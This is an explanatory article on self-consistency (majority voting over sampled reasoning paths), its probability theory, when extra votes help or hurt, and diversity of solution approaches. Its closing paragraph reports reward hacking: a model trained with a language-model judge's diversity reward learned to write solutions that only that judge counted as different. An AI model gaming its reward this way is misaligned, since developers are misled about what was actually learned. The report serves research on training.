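# Self-consistency voting and ensembling over alternative problem decompositions

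## What is voted on when a model answers the same question many times?

Self-consistency means asking a language model the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It belongs to the older family of ensemble methods, which combine several predictions in the hope that their separate mistakes cancel out. It needs no extra training, human labels or second model to grade the answers, which probably explains much of its popularity. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) counts it among the simplest and most widely used ways to use extra computation on a question, and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) still treats it as the baseline for newer methods to beat.

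The same counting works when the votes come from elsewhere, such as from splitting the question into sub-questions in several ways or from asking several models. Voting is appealing in each case because answers reached separately are likely to be right when they agree. But answers based on the same mistake also agree, and telling the two cases apart requires some care about what exactly is counted.

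### From one token to a reasoning path

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same text on every run. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so a second run can depart from the first at any word and finish somewhere else. How far the runs spread depends on a setting called temperature. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the rule as

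$$\Pr(y) = \frac{\exp(u_y/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'}/T)}$$

where $u_y$ is the score of token $y$ and $T$ is the temperature. Take two tokens whose scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1 the better one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other; at 0.5 the ratio rises to 7.4, and at 2 it falls to 1.6. Near zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. High temperatures buy variety at the price of more nonsense, so practitioners usually restrict the draw to the few most probable tokens.

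Random variation would help little if the model wrote only a number. Chain-of-thought prompting gets it to write intermediate steps first, either by showing it worked examples or by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Xiao and Zhu illustrate this with the average of 2, 4 and 9. Given only the question, the model answers 6. When the prompt includes a worked example, the model adds the numbers to get 15, divides by three, and answers 5. A *reasoning path* is one sampled chain of written steps that ends in a final answer. Since each step builds on the text before it, an early mistake usually carries through to the end, and a different opening can lead to entirely different steps.

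In a reasoning path, the model finds its own steps within a single run. A *decomposition* makes the steps more explicit by splitting the question into sub-questions and then combining their answers. For example, to name the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born, one first asks for the country and then for its capital. If a sub-question is still too hard, the model or its user can split it again. This produces a *decomposition tree*, with the original question at the root and questions simple enough to answer directly at the leaves.

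### Five paths through one problem

In an invented problem, a bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls. It sells three quarters of the rolls in the morning and 10 more in the afternoon. How many rolls are left? Suppose a model, sampled five times on the same prompt, writes the following.

| Path | Written steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 96 rolls. Three quarters of 96 is 72, which leaves 24. 24 − 10 = 14. | 14 |
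| 2 | A quarter of the trays remain after the morning, so 3 trays, or 24 rolls. 24 − 10 = 14. | 14 |
| 3 | 12 × 8 = 96 rolls. Three quarters are gone, so 24 are left. | 24 |
| 4 | 12 × 8 = 92 rolls. Three quarters of 92 is 69, which leaves 23. 23 − 10 = 13. | 13 |
| 5 | 12 × 8 = 96 rolls. The bakery sells 72 and then 10, which makes 82. | 82 |

Paths 1 and 2 both reach 14, the first by counting rolls and the second by counting trays. Path 3 leaves out the afternoon, path 4 contains a multiplication error, and path 5 gives the number of rolls sold instead of the number left.

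Strictly speaking, the vote is on the final answers that a program extracts from the paths, so the extraction rule can affect the result. Wang and colleagues used prompts whose worked examples all ended with the words "The answer is", and for arithmetic their parser took the first number after that phrase. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) grades answers to similar word problems by taking the last number in the text. If path 1 had ended with "so 14 rolls are left out of 96", the last-number rule would have recorded 96. The program also has to merge different forms of the same value. In a coin-flipping example from Xiao and Zhu, one path ends in 3/8 and another in 0.375, and comparing them as strings would produce two candidates with one vote each. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that one model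 appeared to give 20 different answers on a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, until responses that matched none of the options were excluded from the count.

With the answers extracted, the rest is arithmetic. Write $m$ for the number of samples and $a_i$ for the answer from path $i$. Self-consistency returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for answer $a$. "Arg max" picks the answer with the largest sum. In the bakery example, 14 has two votes and 24, 13 and 82 have one each, so the method returns 14. In this literature, the answer with the most votes is usually called the *majority answer*, even if, as here, it has fewer than half of them. Its share of the votes, here two out of five or 40%, is the *agreement rate*. The formula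 does not settle ties. If path 5 had also ended in 24, the result would depend on the programmer's tie-breaking rule.

### Why the reasoning drops out

Nothing in the formula refers to the steps. Wang and colleagues treat the reasoning path $r$ as a latent variable, something the model generates on the way to an answer and that the method then sums over. The probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is the total over every path that ends there:

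$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid q)$$

Nobody can list all the paths, but the share of sampled votes for an answer approximates its total probability at the chosen temperature. This estimate is rough when the sample is small. For an answer with a true probability of one half, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five independent samples and about 8 with forty.

Summing probabilities over all the paths that lead to each answer can favor a different answer from the one given by the single most probable path. Suppose the most probable path through the bakery problem has probability 0.20 and ends in 24, while three less probable paths, with probabilities 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, all end in 14. The total for 14 is then 0.35, which is larger than the 0.20 for 24. Wang and colleagues report a real example of this kind from PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The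 problem is to find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile ride, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled path subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25, and another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

There is also a practical reason to ignore the steps and vote only on the final answers. Two sampled paths hardly ever match word for word, so a vote on whole texts would nearly always end in a tie among all of them. Short answers from a fixed set can match, so the method as it stands is limited to tasks with such answers. Wang and colleagues point out that applying it to essays or summaries would first require some measure of whether two texts agree.

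The drawback is that a path gets a full vote however it reached its answer. When PaLM-540B was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, one path gave the city a population of about 88,000 and Albany, New York about 95,000, and correctly answered no. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not exactly correct, yet the path counts the same as one with the right figures.

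Such figures are *premises*, intermediate judgments from which a path derives its final answer. A *conclusion-based vote* counts only final answers, and self-consistency is the standard example. A *premise-based vote* is taken on each premise in turn, and the conclusion follows from the winning premises. The two can return different answers because paths can reach the same conclusion from conflicting premises.

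### What the first experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested four language models of between 20 and 540 billion parameters. For each arithmetic question, the prompt contained eight handwritten worked examples. They sampled 40 reasoning paths per question and took the majority answer, then repeated this ten times and averaged the results. They compared these results with those from a single greedy path using the same prompt. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, while the smallest model, UL2, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Gains on commonsense questions were more modest, for instance from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps. The first few paths gave most of the benefit, so they recommend starting with five or ten to limit computation.

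A plain count treats a path the model considers likely and one it considers unlikely as equals. This seems wasteful, and Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability of its path. The raw probability is a product of one factor per token, so it shrinks as a path gets longer, and a few short paths can swamp all the others; with these weights PaLM-540B reached only 59.9% on GSM8K. They then corrected for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

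$$w_i = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(t_k \mid \text{prompt, question}, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\right)$$

where $t_1$ to $t_K$ are the tokens of path $i$. That gave 74.1%, against 74.4% for the unweighted count. The corrected weights turned out to be nearly equal across paths, so weighting by them amounted to counting. The paper takes this as a sign that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and its incorrect solutions. A further variant is more telling. When the researchers averaged the corrected weights for each answer instead of adding them up, accuracy collapsed to 22.1%. Averaging removes the number of votes from the score, and apparently the number of votes was where nearly all the information lay.

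More recent work has not overturned this. Althoubi tested seven confidence-weighted voting schemes on eight models and five benchmarks, a total of 280 combinations, and none beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest, so weighting could add little accuracy.

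These accuracy figures are out of date. GSM8K was released in 2021 and is now too easy for leading models. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), language models took roughly three years to pass 90% on it. Harder successors have also become too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the maximum and their scores no longer separate them. They found that the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

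On tests like these, few errors are left for a vote to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) drew up to 15 paths per problem from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its MATH-500 score rose from 98% to 99.6%, a difference of at most eight problems, using about fifteen times the computation. A second model picked the most consistent answer, so this was not quite a plain vote count. Althoubi's figures suggest that the gains are small more because the test is easy than because the method has become less effective. On MATH-500, models that reason at length before answering started between 94.8% and 96.4% and gained 1.1 points from eight samples, while models without such reasoning started lower and gained 3.5. Both groups gained about a quarter of the points still available to them. PaLM-540B had many more points left to gain in 2022, and its 17.9-point gain was about 41% of them,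 though it used 40 samples and was measured against a greedy baseline.

### Three sources of votes

All of these results come from *resampling one prompt*. The question, the worked examples and the model stay fixed, and only the random draws differ. The sampled paths may still solve the problem in different ways, as the two correct bakery paths do, but this isn't guaranteed.

*Changing the decomposition* alters the sub-questions. For the bakery, the sub-questions could be how many rolls there were, how many went in the morning and how many in the afternoon, or they could be how many trays remained at midday and how many rolls that makes. Each decomposition yields a final answer that can count as a vote. A new decomposition normally involves a new prompt, but rewording the question or shuffling the worked examples leaves the sub-questions unchanged. Wang and colleagues tried such lighter changes,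 with one greedy path per prompt. PaLM-540B reached 58.9% on GSM8K with forty different sets of worked examples and 59.6% with forty reorderings of one set, far below the 74.4% from resampling. Neither experiment tested a change of sub-questions.

*Changing the model* means collecting votes from different models. In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues took one greedy path each from PaLM-540B and LaMDA-137B, a weaker Google model, and the pair scored 36.9% on GSM8K. Two models that disagree produce a tie, and if ties are broken at random, the pair's expected accuracy is the average of the models' own scores, 56.5% and 17.1%, which is 36.8%. Adding GPT-3, which scored 14.6% alone, made two of the three models weak, and the score fell to 33.3%. The experiment shows that weak models drag down a strong one, but it does not show how several strong models would perform together.

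The three sources differ in what the voters share. Resampled paths share the prompt and the model. Different decompositions of one question usually share the model and always share the original question's wording, including any ambiguity. Even separate models may have been trained on much of the same text. Anything the voters share can cause a *shared error*, in which several of them reach the same wrong answer for the same reason. Counting votes can't distinguish a shared error from agreement on the correct answer.

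## Why can the most common answer be more reliable than a single answer?

An early argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a jury chooses between two verdicts, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same probability $p$ of picking the correct one, with $p$ above one half. It also assumes that the voters decide independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger jury is right more often than that of a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

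For $n$ voters, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

where each term is the probability that exactly $j$ voters are right. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. Three voters are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Eleven voters reach 75.3%, and 101 voters about 98%.

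The improvement comes from close votes. Two extra voters can change the result of a three-person vote only if it stands at two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. They overturn a wrong majority with probability 0.288 × 0.36, or 10.4%, and a right one with probability 0.432 × 0.16, or 6.9%, so accuracy rises by 3.5 points. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, uses the general rule for going from $2k+1$ votes to $2k+3$:

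$$P_{2k+3} - P_{2k+1} = \binom{2k+1}{k+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{k+1}\,(2p-1)$$

The sign of the last factor determines whether extra votes raise or lower accuracy. It is negative when $p$ is below one half, so if each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time with three votes and 24.7% with eleven. The factor $p(1-p)$ determines how quickly the effect of extra votes shrinks. It is largest at one half, so accuracy keeps changing over many votes when $p is near one half, but levels off after a few when $p$ is far from it. On yes-or-no questions where a coin decides ties, adding a vote to an odd number doesn't improve accuracy, so two votes are exactly as accurate as one, and four as accurate as three.

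Resampling a language model fits Condorcet's assumption of independence better than a real jury does, since jurors all hear the same witnesses and are rarely independent. On a fixed prompt, every run draws from the same probabilities with fresh random numbers, so for any one question the paths are independent and equally likely to be right. (Votes from different models or decompositions need not be independent, and can then help much less.) But $p$ is not always above one half. If a model misreads a question and is right in only 10% of its runs, the same arithmetic means that adding runs makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

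### When there are many possible answers

Most questions people ask a model have more than two possible answers. More than half of the votes is still enough to win, as *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes in its mathematical model of multi-agent AI systems, but the correct answer can also win with a smaller share if the wrong votes are split among several answers. As the sample grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

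Suppose a model answers a question correctly 35% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over thirteen wrong answers, each has a probability of 5%. In 40 samples, the correct answer then appears about 14 times and each wrong answer about twice, so the correct answer almost always wins the vote. If a single wrong answer instead has a probability of 40%, that answer wins with enough samples, even though a single sample is just as accurate as before.

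How fast the vote converges depends on how far apart the probabilities are. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove two bounds. If the correct answer is the most probable one, then

$$\Pr(\text{correct answer wins}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k=2}^{K} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

and if some wrong answer $k$ is more probable than the correct one, then

$$\Pr(\text{correct answer wins}) \le e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

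Here $N$ is the number of samples and $K$ is the number of different answers the model can give. The correct answer has probability $p_1$, and the wrong answers have probabilities $p_2$ to $p_K$. Each term in the sum is an upper bound on the probability that a particular wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the correct one.

The square roots come from a standard technique, the Chernoff bound. Each sample adds one to the correct answer's lead over answer $k$ with probability $p_1$, takes one away with probability $p_k$, and otherwise leaves the lead alone. For any positive number $t$, the chance that the lead is zero or less after $N$ samples is at most the $N$th power of

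$$1 - p_1 - p_k + p_1 e^{-t} + p_k e^{t}$$

This expression is smallest when $e^t = \sqrt{p_1/p_k}$, where it equals $1 - (\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2$. Since $1-x$ is never larger than $e^{-x}$, the exponential form follows.

In the scattered case the squared gap is 0.135. With 40 samples, each of the thirteen terms is about 0.004, so the bound guarantees that the vote is correct with probability at least 94%. The true probability is above 99%. With 16 samples, the terms add up to more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, although the vote already works fairly well. A simpler bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) depends only on the number of wrong answers and the margin $\gamma$ between the two most probable answers. Each exponential term becomes $e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$. This bound is looser, and in the same example it takes 100 samples to guarantee 86%,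 but it shows clearly how the margin affects the number of samples needed. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed for the same exponent.

In the case with a 40% wrong answer, the two leading answers are close. The squared gap is only 0.0017, so the upper bound on the correct answer's chance of winning is still 94% at 40 samples and drops to 19% at 1,000. If the remaining 25% of samples never repeat an answer, the correct answer wins about 43% of the time with ten samples, 36% with 40 and 3% with 1,000. Accuracy on this question therefore rises above the 35% of a single sample before it falls. A few samples are enough to rule out the scattered errors, but it takes many more for the 40% answer to reliably beat the 35% answer. At the sample sizes most people use, voting can therefore seem to help on a question where it must eventually fail.

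When wrong answers are scattered, a correct answer can win with a third of the votes, but this does not happen often in practice. Althoubi looked at questions on which between one and three of a model's eight samples were right. The most common answer was correct on 9.8% of these questions for models that reason at length before answering, and on 14.4% for models that do not. Voting therefore helps mostly on questions that the model already gets right more often than not.

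### Why more votes can lower a test score

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the accuracy of self-consistency "improves monotonically with N", with diminishing returns after about 40 samples. That is true of a yes-or-no question with $p$ above one half. Over a set of questions it can be false, even if the model is right more often than not on average. An example is a test of yes-or-no questions where the model is right 70% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the others.

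| Votes per question | Accuracy on the 70% questions | Accuracy on the 40% questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 56.8% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 58.4% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 17.4% | 57.4% |
| 101 | about 100% | about 2% | about 51% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The score rises at first because extra votes raise accuracy on the easier half of the questions faster than they lower it on the harder half. After eleven votes, accuracy on the easier half is nearly perfect and can barely improve. Accuracy on the harder half is still falling, because it started at 40%, which is closer to one half, and so changes more slowly. As the number of votes keeps growing, the model approaches getting only the easier half right, which is a lower score than it had with a single vote.

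Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, gave the first account of this effect. For a test with two kinds of yes-or-no question and a score that rises and then falls, they derive the best number of votes, up to rounding:

$$N^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_e-1}{1-2p_h}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_h(1-p_h)}{p_e(1-p_e)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of easy questions and $p_e$ and $p_h$ are the model's chances of being right on an easy and a hard question. The example above gives 10.4, close to the actual peak at eleven. The opposite pattern also occurs. In a simulation with easy questions at 65% and hard ones at 10%, accuracy first fell and then recovered, since the hard questions had little left to lose.

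Chen and colleagues had noticed the effect in real data when they sampled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on several multiple-choice tests, including 500 fact-checking questions from AVeriTeC. As the number of samples per question increased from 2 to 1,000, the score on AVeriTeC rose and then fell. The score improved steadily on questions where the correct answer was the model's most probable answer, and got steadily worse on the rest. On one of the questions that got worse, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time.

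A model's accuracy with one sample therefore does not determine how voting will change it. Liu shows five accuracy curves that all start at 75%; one stays flat, one falls, one rises slowly, and the other two reverse direction. A model has a flat curve if it is always right on three quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, since it scores 75% with any number of votes. A model that is right 70% of the time on every yes-or-no question starts lower but reaches 92% with eleven votes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind in experiments on two language tests with two possible answers per question.

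Extrapolating such a curve is risky. Liu proves that nine samples per question, for example, are enough to estimate the accuracy of votes of up to nine samples, but adding more questions does not determine the accuracy of larger votes, because two sets of questions can produce the same results at nine samples and diverge later. Chen and colleagues accurately predicted the results of larger votes on AVeriTeC after fitting their model to runs of between 2 and 100 samples, but they assumed a particular exponential shape for each question's curve.

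Voting can lower accuracy on a surprisingly large number of questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested voting on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, using 64 samples from two small models that do not reason at length. Voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet the overall scores rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the largest gains on single questions (66 and 70 points) exceeded the largest losses (47 and 46). On this test as a whole, someone who cannot tell which questions voting will harm is still slightly better off voting. But on the 151 questions that the study had set aside to confirm its predictions, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without the vote.

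### How much voting adds to current models

Althoubi compared eight samples with one on harder tests as well as on MATH-500. The comparison used four open reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and four models without such reasoning. AIME, in the table below, is an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

| Benchmark | Gain with long reasoning (points) | Gain without long reasoning (points) |
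|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| AIME | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 3.5 |

The reasoning models gained about twice as much from voting as the others on AIME, where they had more room to improve than on MATH-500. Condorcet's condition helps to explain this. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B got fewer than half of its samples right on 80% of the AIME problems, so correct answers rarely formed a majority. With the mode on, that figure fell to 17%. A stronger model can thus benefit more from voting than a weaker one, as long as the test is hard enough that single samples still often fail.

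On easy tests the gains are so small that they are hard to measure. In Loo's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.6 points on MATH-500, 1.2 of them from going from one sample to three. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained 0.4 points over 20 samples on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. That is one question out of 250. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten samples and slipped beyond fifteen, which Loo attributes to noise on problems the model already solves. Such noise can't explain the drop under a plain vote, because if each sample has a better than even chance of being correct, extra independent votes make the correct answer more likely to win. The drop may come from harder questions, from the second model that chose among the answers, or from chance.

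On harder questions, the gain from majority voting levels off as more samples are added. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five open reasoning models on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond. Averaged over models and tests, a majority vote scored 78.27% with 32 samples, 78.63% with 128 and 78.71% with 256. Eight times the computation raised the score by less than half a percentage point. Together with Althoubi's figures, this suggests that nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few dozen samples, and probably much of it from the first eight. Both studies used open models with at most about 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may level off at a different point.

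Accuracy plateaus below a perfect score, sometimes far below. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the weakest result with 256 samples was 56.6%, for Gemma 4-E4B on AIME 2025, and the best was 96.6%, for the larger Gemma 4-26B on the same problems. A vote of that size has nearly converged on each model's most probable answer, so most of the remaining errors must come from questions where that answer is wrong, and more samples from the same prompt would not correct them.

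*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* examines these remaining errors. It took 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems from 2025 and 2026. The majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases, while the correct answer appeared at least once among the samples in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among the sampled answers could have fixed fewer than half of the errors. Eight more samples from the same model seldom helped. They could replace the majority answer only if at least five agreed on a different one, which rarely happened, and seven or more never did. On questions where the first vote was wrong, the new samples mostly failed to agree on any answer. A wrong majority answer can be either a mistake the model makes consistently or just the most common of many different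 errors.

Using the same samples differently can help more than drawing more of them. Althoubi tested confidence weighting with eight samples and found no reliable gain, but Zhou and colleagues raised the score at 256 samples from 78.71% to 79.71% by giving more weight to paths in which the model was more certain over the last 500 tokens. The improvement varied from model to model. Another method, Adaptive-Consistency, stops sampling a question once its answers agree strongly enough. It used an average of 26 samples per question and scored 78.65%, almost the same as a fixed vote of 256, with 36% of the tokens.

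## Do repeated samples solve a problem in different ways?

Once a vote has settled on a model's most probable answer, more samples of the same kind will not change it, but samples that solve the problem differently might. In the bakery example, path 2 counts trays and never multiplies 12 by 8, so it could not have made the multiplication error in path 4. If path 2 had only reworded path 1, it could have made the same error at the same step.

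### What counts as a different approach

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines *approach-level diversity* as differences in strategy between correct solutions to the same problem. Under this definition, two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem (such as defining an auxiliary function instead of substituting directly), or in their viewpoint (such as treating a figure through coordinates or through classical geometry). Differences in wording, notation, layout and the amount of explanation do not count.

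To test whether people can apply this definition, the researchers collected 80 pairs of model-written solutions to 20 problems from MATH, the dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn. They judged that half of the pairs shared an approach. Seventeen annotators gave two independent labels per pair, and the two labels agreed on 80% of the pairs. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the boundary between approaches is evidently unclear in those two subjects.

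Human labels are slow to collect, so Lee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. The researchers settled disputes between the human annotators, and GPT-5.2 matched the resulting labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had been unanimous. The other ten mismatches must therefore be among the 16 disputed pairs, where it did no better than a coin toss. GPT-5.2 is reliable on clear cases, but unclear ones add some noise to its counts.

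### Why common measures mistake paraphrase for variety

Researchers have usually measured variety more cheaply, by comparing texts. An n-gram distance compares short runs of words. With runs of two words, it is

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|G(A) \cap G(B)|}{|G(A) \cup G(B)|}$$

where $G(A)$ is the collection of adjacent word pairs in solution $A$. Consider "y = mx + b" and "mx − y + b = 0", two ways of writing the same line. If every space marks a word boundary, so that "mx" is a single word, the first has four adjacent pairs and the second has six, and they share only "+ b". The distance is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, close to the maximum of 1, although nothing mathematical has changed. An embedding distance instead turns each text into a vector with a neural network and measures the angle between the vectors. This is less literal, but the vector still reflects how a solution is written.

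Both measures also sometimes make different approaches look alike, because correct solutions to a problem restate the same conditions, go through the same setup and format the answer similarly. On the median problem, a word from one correct solution appeared on average in 61% of all the correct solutions. Where this overlap was high, both measures became much worse at telling approaches apart, since the shared text outweighed the few lines that showed the strategy.

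Lee and colleagues then rewrote solutions without changing the approach. Light changes to wording and notation moved pairs with the same approach further apart than original pairs with different approaches. In a wider test of five measures, including a count of distinct equations, most distinguished four solutions that used one approach from four that used two. The measures were far less reliable when both sets contained several approaches. A higher temperature will probably raise all these scores, but that would not prove that the model has found another method.

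### How many approaches turn up in a set of samples

Some problems can be solved in only a few ways. To find problems that allow more, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 propose four plans per problem and kept a plan only if Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could reach the correct answer with it. A problem qualified if at least three distinct plans remained, which was true of 48.6% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, and 32.9% in MATH, but only 0.7% in GSM8K. The procedure also dropped problems with short solutions, which may partly explain the low GSM8K figure.

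On qualifying problems from MATH, the researchers estimated *coverage*, the expected number of approaches among 16 correct samples. If a model has produced $M$ correct solutions, and the judge has put $n_i$ of them in group $i$, then

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right)$$

Each term is the chance that a random 16 of the $M$ solutions include at least one from group $i$. Average coverage was 2.30 for Qwen2.5-3B before any further training and 1.96 for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. So 16 correct samples include about two approaches on average, on problems that have at least three.

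The votes may be more uniform than that number suggests. Suppose 64 correct solutions fall into groups of 60, 3 and 1 by approach. In a random sample of 16, the large group always appears, the group of three appears 58% of the time and the single solution 25%, so coverage is 1 + 0.58 + 0.25 = 1.83, even though 94% of the solutions use one approach. Comparing solutions in pairs avoids this problem. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this for another base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A judge model found different approaches in 11.1% of the pairs of correct solutions, though there were only 25 pairs.

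In *GlobalRAG*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decompose a question into a plan of sub-questions before searching for the answers. They sampled it five times on each of 125 questions from Bamboogle, a test that requires combining several facts. Of the 625 answers, 254 were correct, and merging duplicate plans within each question left 144 distinct plans.

The 144 plans amount to 57% of the 254 correct answers, but this ratio can overstate variety because a question that the model answered correctly only once contributes one plan out of one. The correct answers come from between 51 and 125 questions, so between 19 and 93 of the plans are additional plans for a question that already had one. Even the lower figure assumes that the merging removed rewordings, and Luo and colleagues describe no check for them. For example, "In which country was Einstein born?" and "What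 was Einstein's country of birth?" might have counted as different sub-questions. Luo and colleagues claim only that some diversity exists, which is about as much as the count can support. The count also leaves out the 371 wrong answers, so it cannot show whether the model's errors came from a common plan.

### What different approaches add to a vote

Lee and colleagues tested whether variety of approach makes a vote more accurate. For each problem, they took the plans that had passed their filter and had a model write several solutions under each. They then formed equal-sized sets of solutions, drawn evenly from one, two or four plans. Because they picked the plans at random, a single solution was equally likely to be right in every kind of set, so any difference in voting accuracy had to come from how the votes combined.

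| Model | 16 votes, one approach | 16 votes, two approaches | 16 votes, four approaches | 4 votes, four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% | 66.0% |

Spreading the same number of votes over four approaches instead of one raised accuracy by 6.4 to 12.4 points. For two of the three models, four votes from four approaches did slightly better than sixteen from one. A likely explanation is that a model often cannot carry out a particular approach on a particular problem. If all sixteen votes use that approach, most of them fail together, but if they are split evenly over four approaches, only four do.

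These gains are measured against sets of samples that all followed one assigned plan, not against ordinary self-consistency, where the model is free to choose the plan it handles best or mix several. The plans also came from a stronger model and had already led to a correct answer at least once. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, the sixteen-vote score rose only from 67.4% to 69.8%. The next section compares voting over deliberately different decompositions with plain resampling.

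An additional approach also helps little if the model cannot carry it out. In a side experiment, the same researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions with different approaches, and another to write one approach in three formats. The first copy was 11.7 points more accurate on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where only a stronger model had managed the alternatives, the difference was 3.5 points, which could have been chance.

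### Training for correct answers narrows the range

Developers now train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model samples several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with the correct final answer, and an update makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way for 100 steps on MATH. Its single-sample accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 15.2% to 27.8%, while its coverage on the MATH problems fell from 2.302 to 1.786. For the 7B model, accuracy rose from 19.1% to 37.1% and coverage fell from 1.956 to 1.761. Three repetitions with the smaller model gave an average coverage of 1.707, and a run of 200 steps lowered it to 1.450. Coverage also fell when a different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, was the judge.

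This can happen because the reward depends only on the final answer. A model that solves every problem with one approach therefore scores as well as one that can use four. If one approach succeeds slightly more often, it earns more reward, and the model comes to use it instead of the others.

Rewarding variety did not solve the problem. Methods that favor different wording, embeddings or equations left the 3B model's coverage between 1.52 and 1.88. With one of these methods, about 81% of the later gain in textual variety came from solutions that shared an approach but looked less alike. When the reward was based on a language model's judgment of variety, a separate judge found coverage of only 1.43 to 1.50, lower than after training for correctness alone. The trained model had learned to write solutions that only the judge used in training classified as different.

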